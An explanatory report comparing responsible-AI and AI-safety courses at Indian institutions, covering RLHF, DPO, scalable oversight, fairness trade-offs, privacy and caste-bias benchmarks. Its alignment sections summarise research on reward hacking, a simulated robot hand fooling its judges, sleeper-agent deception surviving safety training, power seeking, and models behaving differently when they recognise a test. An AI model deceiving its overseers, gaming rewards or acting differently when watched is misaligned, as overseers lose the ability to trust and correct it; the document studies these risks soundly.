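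The safety course starts with transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots, then covers ways to change a model's behaviour. With task vectors, for example, developers fine-tune a copy of a model to be abusive, work out how its parameters differ from the original's, and subtract that difference from the original to make it more polite. One unit covers attacks on language models and ways to make the models more robust. The final topic covers superalignment, the problem of aligning systems much more capable than people, and the "alignment paradox", the worry that the better a model understands good behaviour, the easier it may be to turn towards bad behaviour. Mukherjee and Goyal's description of AI safety includes "norms and policies", but none of their 17 topics is about law or policy.

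Interpretability is the only subject on both lists, and it probably means something different in each. IIT Kharagpur's *CS60016 AI and Ethics* (2023), taught that year by Niloy Ganguly, lists papers mostly about explaining a classifier's decisions. The safety course teaches activation patching, in which a researcher runs a model on "The capital of Kerala is" and again on "The capital of Odisha is", then copies some internal numbers from the second run into the first. If the answer changes from Thiruvananthapuram to Bhubaneswar, those numbers carry the information about the state.

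Ganguly's version also covered robustness, so the boundary between ethics and safety has shifted with the teacher. Mukherjee once included some alignment in the ethics course too. *AI and Ethics (CS60016)*, his introductory slides for an earlier edition, ended with a few safety problems, including reward hacking and scalable oversight. The 2026 ethics syllabus lists neither, but it still recommends Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which argues that machines pursuing fixed objectives are dangerous and should instead be uncertain about what people want.

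The same slides list Google as the course's sponsor. Mukherjee (2020), in *AI and Ethics (CS60016)*, attributed the funding to a Google TensorFlow award and hoped that the best student implementations of fairness research would go into TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software. The award doesn't seem to have kept out subjects awkward for Google, since Mukherjee (2022), in *AI and Ethics (CS60016)*, listed a guest lecture on auditing online information retrieval, Google's main business. The 2026 edition lists no sponsor.

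### How comparisons become a reward

The safety course centres on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3, which was trained only to continue text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions.

The researchers hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers. After fine-tuning GPT-3 on these examples, the researchers had it produce several answers to each prompt, and the contractors ranked four to nine of them at a time. Ranking is an efficient way to collect data because ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36.

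The researchers then trained a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r. It turns a difference in scores into a prediction about which answer a person will prefer:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training lowers the following loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

Suppose a woman asks the voice lender's chatbot why it refused her a loan. Answer A gives the reason and explains how to appeal, while answer B apologises and gives no reason. The labeller prefers A. If the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2, the difference is 1, the predicted chance of preferring A is σ(1) = 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.31. Training lowers the loss by raising A's score relative to B's. The loss depends only on the difference, so scores of 11.2 and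 10.2 would give the same result.

With a single comparison, training would keep widening the gap, but when labellers disagree, the gap stops growing. If 73 out of 100 labellers prefer A, the average loss is lowest at a gap of about 1.

### How reinforcement learning uses the reward

The next stage needs no more human judgements. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Left to itself, this process would lead to reward hacking, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

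maximise (average reward) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the starting model, and KL measures how far apart their probabilities are. A large β keeps the model close to the starting model.

The best model can be found exactly by multiplying each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescaling the results to add up to 100 per cent. Suppose there are only two possible answers, A and B, and the starting model gives A 20 per cent of the time. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's and β = 1, the odds of A rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × 2.72 = 0.68, so the trained model gives A about 40 per cent of the time. With β = 0.25, it gives A about 93 per cent of the time. The labellers' opinions are the same in both cases, but developers decide how strongly the model acts on them by choosing β.

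The method worked well for OpenAI. Labellers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which is the same size, 85 per cent of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. The models still made up facts and usually followed harmful instructions.

### Skipping the reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut, usually called DPO. The exact solution gives the best model for any reward, so it can also run backwards and give the reward for which any model would be best:

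r(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + a constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it disappears when one score is subtracted from another. Putting this expression into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)] − β log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)])

Developers can train the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward, using only the probabilities that the model and a frozen copy of its starting version give to each answer.

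The loan example shows that the two routes agree. Before training, π and π_ref are the same, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β = 1 and training has raised A from 20 to 40 per cent and lowered B from 80 to 60 per cent. The logarithms are then about 0.70 and −0.30, so the gap is 1 and the loss is 0.31. The reward model gave the same numbers, and reinforcement learning with the same β also ended with A at about 40 per cent.

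In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert explains that DPO uses less computing power and is easier to write from scratch, which presumably helps in a course with two programming assignments. Developers have used DPO or its variants for several well-known models, including Llama 3 Instruct.

DPO has weaknesses too. Its loss depends on the relative probabilities of the two answers, so training can lower the loss while making the good answer rarer. If A fell from 2 per cent to 1 and B from 4 per cent to 0.5, the loss would drop from 0.69 to 0.22, although the model now gave the better answer half as often. The missing probability would go to other answers that nobody had compared. Ordinary DPO also learns from answers collected in advance, often from other models, while reinforcement learning tests the answers the model is giving now. Lambert thinks the choice between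 such algorithms matters far less than the starting model and the data.

The data often contain little human judgement. Lambert says developers commonly use a strong model to pick the better answer in each pair. The developers of two open models went further and took the preferred answers from a large model and the rejected ones from a small model in the same family. This is cheap, but it passes on the stronger model's habits, such as a tendency to write long answers.

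### Scalable oversight

Preference training depends on labellers being able to tell which answer is better. This is easy with a loan letter but hard with a long mathematical proof or a week's work by a software agent. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a correct proof or a wrong one before this training, and 60 labellers in 100 choose the wrong one because it is written more confidently. The reward gap is log(60/40), or about 0.4, in favour of the wrong proof. With β = 0.1, reinforcement learning would produce a model that gives the wrong proof 98 per cent of the time.

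Scalable oversight means trying to supervise systems in cases like this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two standard definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) were concerned with making good use of limited human attention, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) meant supervising systems that might outperform their overseers at most of the skills a task needs. Either problem can occur without the other. A bank with a million simple chatbot conversations a day has too few reviewers, while a mathematician may have all year to read one proof and still miss the error.

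*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) compares three approaches:

- In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, each with a reason to expose the other's mistakes, and a person judges the arguments.
- In recursive reward modelling, AI evaluators help people judge harder work, and people have already helped to train those evaluators on easier work. Errors at one level can carry over to the next.
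- Process supervision scores each step of the reasoning as well as the result. A calculation with two mistakes that cancel out would pass a check of its final answer and fail this one.

The evidence for debate is mainly theoretical. Process supervision has better support, though most of that evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where people can often tell whether a step is right. Scoring a step in a plan to reorganise a hospital is harder, because nobody knows yet whether the plan will work.

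Researchers have also begun to study how the chance of successful oversight changes as the capability gap between a system and its overseer grows, according to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026). This is the right thing to measure because a method that works when the system is slightly more capable may fail when it is far more capable. For now, *Comprehension Audits* finds no documented case of a leading AI company using these protocols in production. Kharagpur students are therefore learning RLHF as an established technique and scalable oversight as a research problem. The course is right to teach RLHF first, because scalable oversight is hard to appreciate without seeing how much RLHF relies on its labellers.

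### Taking only one course

Teaching ethics and safety separately gives each subject a full term. The ethics course requires only the basics of machine learning, probability and programming, and it has time to cover clustering and food delivery as well as the usual examples of lending and hiring. The safety course can spend several weeks on the internal workings of language models. The NPTEL course has only two weeks for privacy and fairness.

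A student who takes only the safety course may learn to train a model on preferences without learning to ask whose preferences they are. Ouyang and colleagues raised this question about their own work on InstructGPT. Their labellers were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and more than 96 per cent of the training data was in English. They found that InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but did not do significantly better on two tests of bias. A student who saw only the headline result could easily assume that a better-aligned model is also fairer.

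The same problem applies to the reward gap of 1. If 73 labellers in 100 prefer A, the other 27 may have been careless, or they may all be Santali speakers for whom A is useless because the appeal form it recommends is in Hindi. The reward model learns the same gap either way, and a model trained on it by reinforcement learning with a low β will nearly always produce A. An ethics student would know to break the results down by language, but also that the breakdown doesn't settle what to do next, because measures of fairness can conflict.

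Students who take only the ethics course learn to audit systems that sort, rank and recommend, which are the systems most likely to affect people in India today. They don't learn why an agent might deceive its auditor or how developers shape a chatbot's behaviour. Russell's book could introduce them to the argument about control, but it is one of seven on the reading list, and the course is built around research papers, so a student could do well without opening it.

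The wider field has a similar division. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) found that more than 80 per cent of research collaborations stay within either safety or ethics, and that the links between the two depend on a small number of authors. Mukherjee works in both areas. His homepage, *Animesh Mukherjee*, lists papers on bias in facial recognition, on harmful answers that get past language models' safeguards, and on unequal speech-recognition errors across thousands of NPTEL lecture videos. IIT Kharagpur lists his Google grant for designing fair algorithms and his Microsoft grant for safety alignment and "model arithmetic", which is also a topic in the safety course. The two courses probably reflect two research programmes more than any belief that students should choose between the subjects.

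By contrast, *Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) describes a single course that covered machine learning, generative models and alignment, and ended with a project on evaluating and reducing risk. Students rated it highly, but an end-of-course survey can't show whether they learned more than they would have in separate courses.

Kharagpur could get much of the benefit of merging the two courses while keeping them separate. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which mapped 3,555 papers, recommends working on problems that safety and ethics researchers already share. Preference training is one that would suit a class. Mukherjee could set a joint assignment in which the safety students train a small model with direct preference optimization (DPO) on comparisons from two groups of labellers who disagree, and the ethics students test how well the model serves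 each group.

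## Responsible AI at IIT Delhi, seen through its reading list

Vijay Keswani's "Responsible AI" course at IIT Delhi covers both fairness and alignment, with two weeks on each. It ran in the second semester of 2025–26 as a special-topics course (COL 8381/864), with two 90-minute classes a week. According to the course page, *Responsible AI* (2026), it aims to teach students about well-documented harms from AI in India and elsewhere, and how to use general techniques to evaluate and reduce the harms of future systems. Students need some probability, statistics and optimisation before they start.

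Weeks 1 to 8 of Keswani's course cover harms that come from a flawed development process, such as collecting unrepresentative data. The remaining weeks cover what happens when an institution uses AI to help or replace its human decision-makers. A project counts for about half the marks, weekly assignments for about 30 per cent and class participation for 20. Unlike the two Kharagpur courses, his has no exam listed.

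His outline puts alignment in weeks 9 and 10, but his dated schedule puts it in weeks 10 and 11, from 17 to 27 March. Explainability was meant to share weeks 7 and 8 with robustness but filled both, so robustness moved to week 9 and alignment started a week later. Alignment lost no class time, though it came late for anyone who had already chosen a project.

| Weeks | Topic in the dated schedule | Required reading |
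|---|---|---|
| 1 | Introduction | None |
| 2 | Data and models | Three texts, including a primer on gender bias in language models in India |
| 3–4 | Fairness and its limitations | Four texts |
| 5–6 | Causation, recourse and social choice | Four texts |
| 7–8 | Interpretability | Six chapters of a textbook |
| 9 | Robustness | A survey of data poisoning |
| 10–11 | Alignment | Six texts |

The readings on recourse cover what a rejected person could do to get a different decision. If the voice lender's model relies on income and district, a woman might be able to raise her income, but she can't easily move house, so an explanation based on her district gives her nothing to act on.

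Social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, is good preparation for alignment. Suppose three people rank three chatbot answers as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting produces no winner. The reward model used in preference training, which Kharagpur students study in detail, would give all three answers the same score, hiding the disagreement.

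### Why fairness measures conflict

The required reading for week 4 includes a proof about COMPAS, American software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both groups, because similar shares of those who received it went on to reoffend. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) showed that both claims were true, and that COMPAS could not meet ProPublica's standard of fairness while meeting Northpointe's.

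Her proof uses four quantities, measured separately for each group:

- p, the base rate: the share of people who reoffend
- PPV, the positive predictive value: the share of people rated high risk who reoffend
- FPR, the false positive rate: the share of non-reoffenders rated high risk
- FNR, the false negative rate: the share of reoffenders rated low risk

They are tied together by one equation:

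FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The equation follows from counting. In a group of N people, the score correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) reoffenders. For each of them, it wrongly flags (1 − PPV) / PPV other people. Dividing the number of wrongly flagged people by the (1 − p)N who don't reoffend gives the FPR. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ.

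The same arithmetic applies to the voice lender after the drought. Its speech software works, but more Santali speakers than Hindi speakers can't repay their loans. The lender rejects everyone its model flags as a likely defaulter.

| | Hindi speakers | Santali speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Would default (p) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |
| Defaulters flagged | 160 | 320 |
| Good borrowers flagged | 40 | 80 |
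| Flagged people who would default (PPV) | 80% | 80% |
| Defaulters missed (FNR) | 20% | 20% |
| Good borrowers rejected (FPR) | 40 of 800 (5%) | 80 of 600 (13.3%) |

The lender's flag is equally reliable in both languages, but Santali speakers who would have repaid were nearly three times as likely to be turned away as Hindi speakers who would have repaid.

The lender could reject only 5 per cent of good Santali-speaking borrowers by flagging 30 of them instead of 80. If it also kept the PPV at 80 per cent, it could flag only 120 of the 400 defaulters and would miss the other 70 per cent. Alternatively, a different model could still catch 320 defaulters while flagging only 30 good borrowers, but then a flag would be right 91 per cent of the time for Santali speakers and 80 per cent for Hindi speakers. The conflict disappears only when the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

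Chouldechova tested the result on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, where 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended within two years. If PPVs and FNRs were equal, those base rates would make the FPR about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS was less likely to miss black reoffenders than white ones. She also calculated that if a judge gave three years to everyone rated high risk and one year to everyone else, a 20-point gap in FPRs would add an average of nearly five months to the sentences of people in the worse-off group who would not have reoffended.

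### Why American fairness methods fail in India

Her equation takes the base rate as given, but that rate comes from records, which in India may be wrong. Dalits, who are at the bottom of the caste order, and Adivasis, India's indigenous peoples, made up 34 per cent of prisoners awaiting trial in 2015 but about 25 per cent of the population. A model trained on such data would rate them as riskier, whether the difference came from crime or from policing. *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues, 2021), the other required reading for week 4, cites these figures.

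The five authors, all at Google, interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who had spent 10 to 30 years working with marginalised communities or on social justice. Eleven were computer or information scientists, nine were activists and six worked in law or public policy. Twenty-four lived in India. Each interview lasted an hour and covered discrimination, data, law and what fairness means in India. The team sorted the transcripts into themes and combined these with an analysis of Indian AI systems and policies since 2009, based on news reports, policy documents and community media.

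Sambasivan and colleagues argue that India lacks much of what made fairness research effective in the United States, so the same statistical test can have much less effect in India. Their example is facial recognition. Researchers in the United States had decades of work on how to measure race, as well as public data and interfaces for testing products. Companies sometimes responded to criticism, and journalists covered the results. Several American bans and pauses on the technology followed.

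Their first finding is that Indian data often don't describe the people they are supposed to describe. About half of Indians were offline at the time, mostly women, rural people and Adivasis. Fairness tests also assume that each record belongs to one person, but women often share phones, and male heads of household answer surveys on their behalf. One interviewee had studied women who took out and repaid loans in male relatives' names to avoid bias in credit scoring. The men were then recorded as good borrowers, while the women had no record of the loans. Using such data to correct a model for bias could make it less fair.

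American proxies often don't carry over either. An American postcode can be a strong indicator of race because of past segregation, but many Indian postcodes contain both slums and expensive homes. Surnames can reveal caste or religion, but India has no large public dataset of names like the American census data. Wealth is also hard to infer from possessions. One computer scientist said that a motorbike is a nuisance in Mumbai, but that someone who owns one in a village might be the richest person there.

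The law differs as well. India's constitution allows reservations, which are quotas for Dalits, Adivasis and other groups in education and public jobs. A quota sets a group's share of places, so it is closer to comparing approval rates than to comparing error rates, the approach American researchers drew from their own law. Sambasivan and colleagues point out that Indian admissions software must combine test scores, students' ranked choices and several quotas across hundreds of programmes, a problem economists had studied but fairness researchers had almost ignored.

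The interviewees also described double standards, saying that companies and the state treated Indians as test subjects and gave them few ways to complain. In Panchkula and Nagpur, for example, Dalit sanitation workers had to wear trackers with cameras and microphones, and some women avoided using the toilet while wearing them. The engineers who build such systems mostly come from privileged castes and may never have experienced discrimination.

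Finally, they found great enthusiasm for AI and little scrutiny of it. Delhi police used facial recognition to help arrest more than a thousand protesters in 2020, although the system had reportedly failed to tell boys from girls. Officials defended it as neutral software that did not take faith into account. Interviewees said Indian technology journalists mostly covered the business side of the industry.

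Sambasivan and colleagues conclude that adjusting a model's outputs for Indian groups could be "window dressing" if nothing else changes. Their programme has three parts:

- **Recontextualise** data and models. Researchers should treat Indian datasets with suspicion, test for bias by caste, religion and region, and work out how fairness methods fit with quotas.
- **Empower** the communities affected. They should help choose the problems and define fairness, and developers should design for cheap devices, poor connections and people who can't read.
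- **Enable** an ecosystem that can hold AI makers to account, including journalists, courts and campaign groups, with open information about data and failures.

Interviews with experts are good evidence of how these failures happen but not of how common they are. The claim that companies ignored Indian complaints, for instance, rests on what interviewees perceived. The recommendations are also broad and not ranked by priority. Even so, the paper prepares students for the possibility that the numbers going into Chouldechova's equation describe the wrong people, which the equation can't reveal.

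### Caste and language bias in current models

Researchers have since built many of the Indian tests that Sambasivan and colleagues asked for. The journalist Christopher reports in *OpenAI is huge in India. Its models are steeped in caste bias* that ChatGPT, while polishing the English in a Dalit sociologist's fellowship application, changed his surname from Singha to Sharma, a name associated with privileged castes.

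Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitBBQ*, measured how often models rely on stereotypes when nobody mentions caste. Kumaraguru, who teaches the Hyderabad course, is one of the authors. They described two people through habits, such as wearing a janeu, the sacred thread associated with Brahmins, and asked questions that the text gave no way to answer. The correct response was always "unknown". The bias score combines how often a model guesses with how often its guesses match the stereotype:

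bias = (share of answers that are guesses) × (2 × share of guesses that fit the stereotype − 1)

The eight models with downloadable weights had an average caste score of 0.60, the highest for any of the six characteristics tested. A model would get that score if it guessed on 80 questions out of 100 and followed the stereotype in 70 of those guesses (0.8 × (2 × 0.875 − 1) = 0.60). Across all six characteristics, the average was 0.05 when the question named the group and 0.31 when it only hinted. Showing the models five worked examples cut the overall score to 0.06, but the caste score was still 0.23. Closed models did better, though Claude 4.5 Haiku also scored 0.23 on caste without worked examples. Only ten people in India checked the caste clues, so the exact figures for caste are less certain than the ranking.

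In *RupeeBias* (2026), Nair, Talaviya and colleagues asked nine models for salary and pricing advice in 39,150 prompts, changing one fact about a person's identity at a time. The answers differed by 20.2 per cent on average, which is like telling one software engineer to expect Rs 9 lakh (Rs 900,000) and an otherwise identical one Rs 11 lakh. The average gap was 8.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, 12.0 for Claude Opus 4.7, 19.0 for GPT-5.4 and 37.9 for the Indian model Sarvam 105B. For most models, the widest gaps were between urban and rural identities, not between castes.

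These gaps don't show that the disadvantaged group always got the lower figure, because erratic answers would also produce large gaps. Nair and colleagues therefore checked whether each model ranked the groups in the same order every time. Sarvam's large gaps were fairly erratic. Claude Opus 4.7 had smaller gaps but the most consistent order, so the same groups kept getting the lower figures. The gaps also changed when the prompts switched from English to Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. DeepSeek V3.2's gap grew from 26.7 to 38.7 per cent, while Claude Haiku 4.5's shrank from 14.3 to 9.3.

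In *Sima AIunty* (2026), Naik, Kar and colleagues changed the caste and income in real matrimonial profiles and had five families of models rate them. Same-caste matches got ratings up to about 30 per cent higher than mixed ones, and Dalit candidates received an extra penalty. The models answered as a bride or groom of a stated caste and judged things like social acceptance. In a 2012 survey, only about 5 per cent of Indian marriages were between castes, so a low rating may accurately predict how families would react. A matchmaking site would still do harm if it used such ratings to decide whose profile to show.

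Safety training also carries over unevenly between languages. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, put 500 prompts to ten models in 12 South Asian languages and had GPT-4o label each answer as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal. Only 12.8 per cent of prompts received the same label in every language. Requiring all 12 labels to match makes the inconsistency look worse than it is. If each translation had an 84 per cent chance of getting the prompt's usual label, all 12 would match only about 12 per cent of the time. Some mismatches are probably GPT-4o's labelling errors, since its agreement with human reviewers was good but far from perfect.

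The electronics and IT ministry's *Inspect India Evals* (2026) had a more reassuring result. All five models refused every harmful request in its multilingual test. Those requests concerned obvious crimes such as hacking and drug-making, whereas Pattnayak and Chowdhuri included contested questions about caste, religion and politics, on which a model's responses can vary more. The models' scores on questions about India's digital identity and payment systems ranged from 20 to 100 per cent. That test penalised both helping fraudsters and refusing ordinary questions, such as how to enrol for an identity number.

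### The alignment readings

The difference between the results for named and hinted caste in *ImplicitBBQ* is also an alignment problem. Developers trained the models to avoid stereotypes when a question names a group, but the stereotypes came back when a question only hinted at one. This probably happened because the training covered the labels and not the habits that go with them, and it doesn't mean the models were hiding anything.

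Keswani requires six readings on alignment and makes two others optional:

| Week | Reading | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bengio and colleagues, *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* | Optional |
| 10 | Ji and colleagues, *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* (30 pages) | Required |
| 10 | Rafailov and colleagues, on direct preference optimization | Required |
| 10 | Amodei and colleagues, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Required |
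| 10 | Yudkowsky, *The AI Alignment Problem: Why It's Hard, and Where to Start* | Optional |
| 11 | Bai and colleagues, *Constitutional AI* | Required |
| 11 | Guan and colleagues, *Deliberative Alignment* | Required |
| 11 | Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* | Required |

Three of the required texts cover methods that companies have used to train chatbots. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, which reduces the need for human labellers. *Concrete Problems* deals with accidents such as reward hacking. The two optional texts deal most directly with catastrophe, so the main case for catastrophic risk in the required reading comes from Ngo and colleagues, at the end of the second week.

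In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) consider what would happen if developers built AGI with the methods they use for chatbots. Human feedback rewards a system for looking good to its supervisors, so a system that understands its own situation could learn to cheat only where they won't notice. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera instead, which fooled the people judging it. Ngo and colleagues expect more capable systems to learn broad goals that conflict with human interests, and then to seek power because it helps achieve most goals, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Kumaraguru's students hear that such a system might also learn to deceive its developers, in which case training would reward its good behaviour and so strengthen the unwanted goals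 behind it.

The early steps of this argument have held up well. Ngo and colleagues found that a 2023 version of GPT-4 could answer 85 per cent of a set of questions about what kind of system it was. Their revised paper also cites a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave after a certain date and found that safety training often failed to remove the behaviour. Because Hubinger's team planted the behaviour, the experiment shows that deception can survive training, but not that it arises by itself. Apollo Research's work on scheming and Anthropic's on reward hacking have since made it more credible that deception can arise by itself. The last step, in which systems with broad goals take control from people, is still a prediction, and Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that many of their concepts are informal.

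*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) tests one part of the argument in Indian languages. It compares how four models, one of them Indian, behave in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada when a prompt looks like a test and when it doesn't. If a model recognises a test in English but not in Kannada, its Kannada answers would better show how it behaves in ordinary use.

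## Four other syllabuses: IIT Kanpur, IIT Palakkad, IIT Bombay and Kerala's technical university

A conventional Indian syllabus on responsible AI has three main parts, on bias, explanation and privacy, and unlike Keswani's course at IIT Delhi, it leaves out alignment. IIT Palakkad, in Kerala, taught such a course in 2022 and 2023, and the state's technical university has a shorter version for engineering colleges. IIT Kanpur has proposed a short compulsory course that includes alignment, while an IIT Bombay course treats safety mainly as protection against attackers.

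### The conventional syllabus at IIT Palakkad

Sahely Bhadra taught the Palakkad course, DS5604, to students who had already taken a course in AI, machine learning or deep learning. IIT Palakkad's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* gives the hours for each topic:

| Topic | Hours |
|---|---|
| AI fundamentals | 3 |
| Introduction to responsible AI | 3 |
| Fairness and bias | 9 |
| Interpretability and explainability | 9 |
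| Ethics and accountability | 3 |
| Privacy | 9 |
| Case studies | 6 |
| **Total** | **42** |

The 42-hour syllabus doesn't include alignment or catastrophic risk. Bhadra covers attacks on privacy but not attempts to make a model misbehave. The class picks three case studies from recommendation systems, medical diagnosis, hiring or education, computer vision and language processing.

The fairness hours cover three points at which engineers can correct a biased model. The voice lender could change the data before training, for example by giving each Santali speaker's record more weight. It could add a penalty during training for making more mistakes on one group. Or it could leave the model alone and lower the pass mark for Santali speakers. The last option is the quickest and works even on a model bought from someone else, but the lender must know each applicant's language when it decides,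 and it doesn't collect that on its form. Bhadra also expects students to estimate how much such corrections reduce accuracy.

Students also learn counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person would have received the same decision if they had belonged to another group. Changing "Santali" to "Hindi" in an applicant's record is not enough to test this, because the garbled transcript of her interview would stay the same. The test also needs a theory of everything else in her application that would have been different.

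### What nine hours on privacy cover

A trained model can reveal information about the people in its training data. Models are often more confident about examples they trained on, so an attacker who can query a model may be able to guess whether it was trained on a particular person's record. If a bank trained a model only on people who had defaulted, correctly guessing that someone's record was included would reveal that they had defaulted.

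One response is federated learning, in which the data stay where they are. Ten hospitals could each train a copy of a model on their own patients' records and send only the changes in its parameters to a central server, which averages them. The hospitals share no records, but the parameter changes can still leak information about patients.

Differential privacy gives a stronger guarantee. A procedure M, which must include some randomness, is ε-differentially private if the following holds for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for every set S of possible results:

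P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

Adding or removing any one person's data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε means more privacy. Researchers often use a looser version that lets the probability exceed that limit by up to a tiny amount δ.

Suppose a bank wants to publish the number of defaulters in a village. Someone who knows who defaulted among everyone except Sita could work out from the exact number whether she did too. The bank can prevent this with the Laplace mechanism, which adds random noise with an average size of 1/ε. Someone who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that Sita had defaulted could then become at most 73 per cent sure if ε = 1, and at most 52.5 per cent sure if ε = 0.1.

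Differential privacy makes published statistics less accurate. With ε = 0.1, a published count is off by 10 on average, which hardly matters for a count of 4,000 but makes a count of 40 unreliable. The error therefore does the most harm to statistics about small groups, including those an auditor would need to show that a lender treats them badly. A course that teaches privacy and fairness together, as Palakkad's does, is a good place to discuss this conflict.

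### Kerala's version for engineering colleges

APJ Abdul Kalam Technological University has regulated academic standards at its affiliated colleges in Kerala since 2014, according to RIT's *APJ Abdul Kalam Technological University (KTU)*. Its elective PECST752, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, has the same title as the Palakkad course. The syllabus, as reproduced on an unofficial student site, also lists the same two textbooks, by Virginia Dignum and Christoph Molnar, and repeats whole lines of the Palakkad syllabus. Palakkad taught its course first, so the university probably adapted Palakkad's syllabus.

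| Part of the syllabus | IIT Palakkad (hours) | Kerala (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction, fairness and bias | 15 | 7 |
| Interpretability | 9 | 10 |
| Ethics and privacy (in Kerala, also security) | 12 | 10 |
| Case studies (in Kerala, also future trends) | 6 | 9 |
| **Total** | **42** | **36** |

The Kerala version keeps Palakkad's list of ways to remove bias but drops group, individual and counterfactual fairness, the definitions of what counts as bias. This is the worst of the cuts, because a student could learn to adjust the lender's pass mark without learning that equal approval rates and equal treatment of good borrowers can conflict, and so without knowing which to aim for. A later module still includes "fairness assessment", where a lecturer could put the definitions back. The Kerala version also drops hiring and education from the case studies.

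The university usefully added SHAP and LIME by name, the Laplace mechanism, and ways to protect AI systems against adversarial attacks, which Palakkad's list omits. A topic called "Emerging trends and technologies in AI ethics" is the only obvious place for a lecturer to bring in alignment.

The two courses also have different learning outcomes. Bhadra's students should be able to "enforce fairness in models" and develop responsible systems for practical problems. The Kerala outcomes are mostly to identify, describe or understand, and the course has no prerequisite. Written exams carry 80 of the 100 marks, and an assignment or small project carries 15. Each of the four modules is worth 15 of the final exam's 60 marks, so students who ignore one at least risk losing a quarter of the exam's marks.

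Careers360 counts 187 colleges under the university. That is an upper limit on how many could offer the elective, since the list includes management schools and not every engineering college teaches computer science. Kerala Timetable's *AIaDS Syllabus* lists the elective among 21 seventh-semester subjects for AI and data science students, and its *CSE Syllabus* has a similar list for computer science. To offer it, a college also needs a willing lecturer and enough students who prefer it to Generative AI or Blockchain and Cryptocurrencies.

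The elective is part of the university's 2024 scheme. Students who entered in 2024 will reach their seventh semester in 2027, so the university still has time to restore the fairness definitions and add an hour or two on alignment.

### Borrowing in place of a national template

In 2021, Satish and Syal suggested that responsible AI could go into the national model curriculum. A good AICTE template would save each state university from writing its own syllabus. But neither the Palakkad nor the Kerala syllabus refers to a template from AICTE or the University Grants Commission. Their resemblance suggests that a standard syllabus can spread, omissions included, when one institution borrows from another.

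A college can also borrow a whole course, as SIT in Karnataka does with Kumaraguru's NPTEL course. SIT students who choose it will hear about power seeking and deception, while students in Kerala who take a course with nearly the same title probably won't. Both groups study engineering at ordinary colleges, and their courses differ because their institutions happened to use different sources.

### IIT Kanpur's fourteen lectures

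IIT Kanpur's planned course, IS301, is the shortest of the four and the only one that would be compulsory for an undergraduate degree in AI. It has 14 lectures of 50 minutes, less than 12 hours in total. Two are on the basics of AI, three on alignment, two on risks, two on the principles of AI ethics, two on transparency and three on policy.

The proposal's summary for the institute's course booklet nevertheless describes a course on how to "identify and remove the biases from AI systems". Bias is one of five topics in the lectures on risks, and fairness is one of four in the lectures on principles. If the topics in each unit get equal time, bias and fairness together will take up less than one of the fourteen lectures. Students who read only the summary would not know that alignment gets three times as much time.

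The syllabus treats alignment narrowly, as a set of training methods. Its three lectures on the subject cover fine-tuning on example answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimization, all of which Kharagpur students study at length, followed by practice with a software library. Goal misspecification comes later, as one of the five risks, so students learn how to train a model on people's preferences before they hear how a system can satisfy its training and still do the wrong thing. Moving the lectures on risks ahead of those on alignment would fix this without adding any lectures. The syllabus doesn't list power seeking, deception or scalable oversight, though a lecturer could mention them under "Safety".

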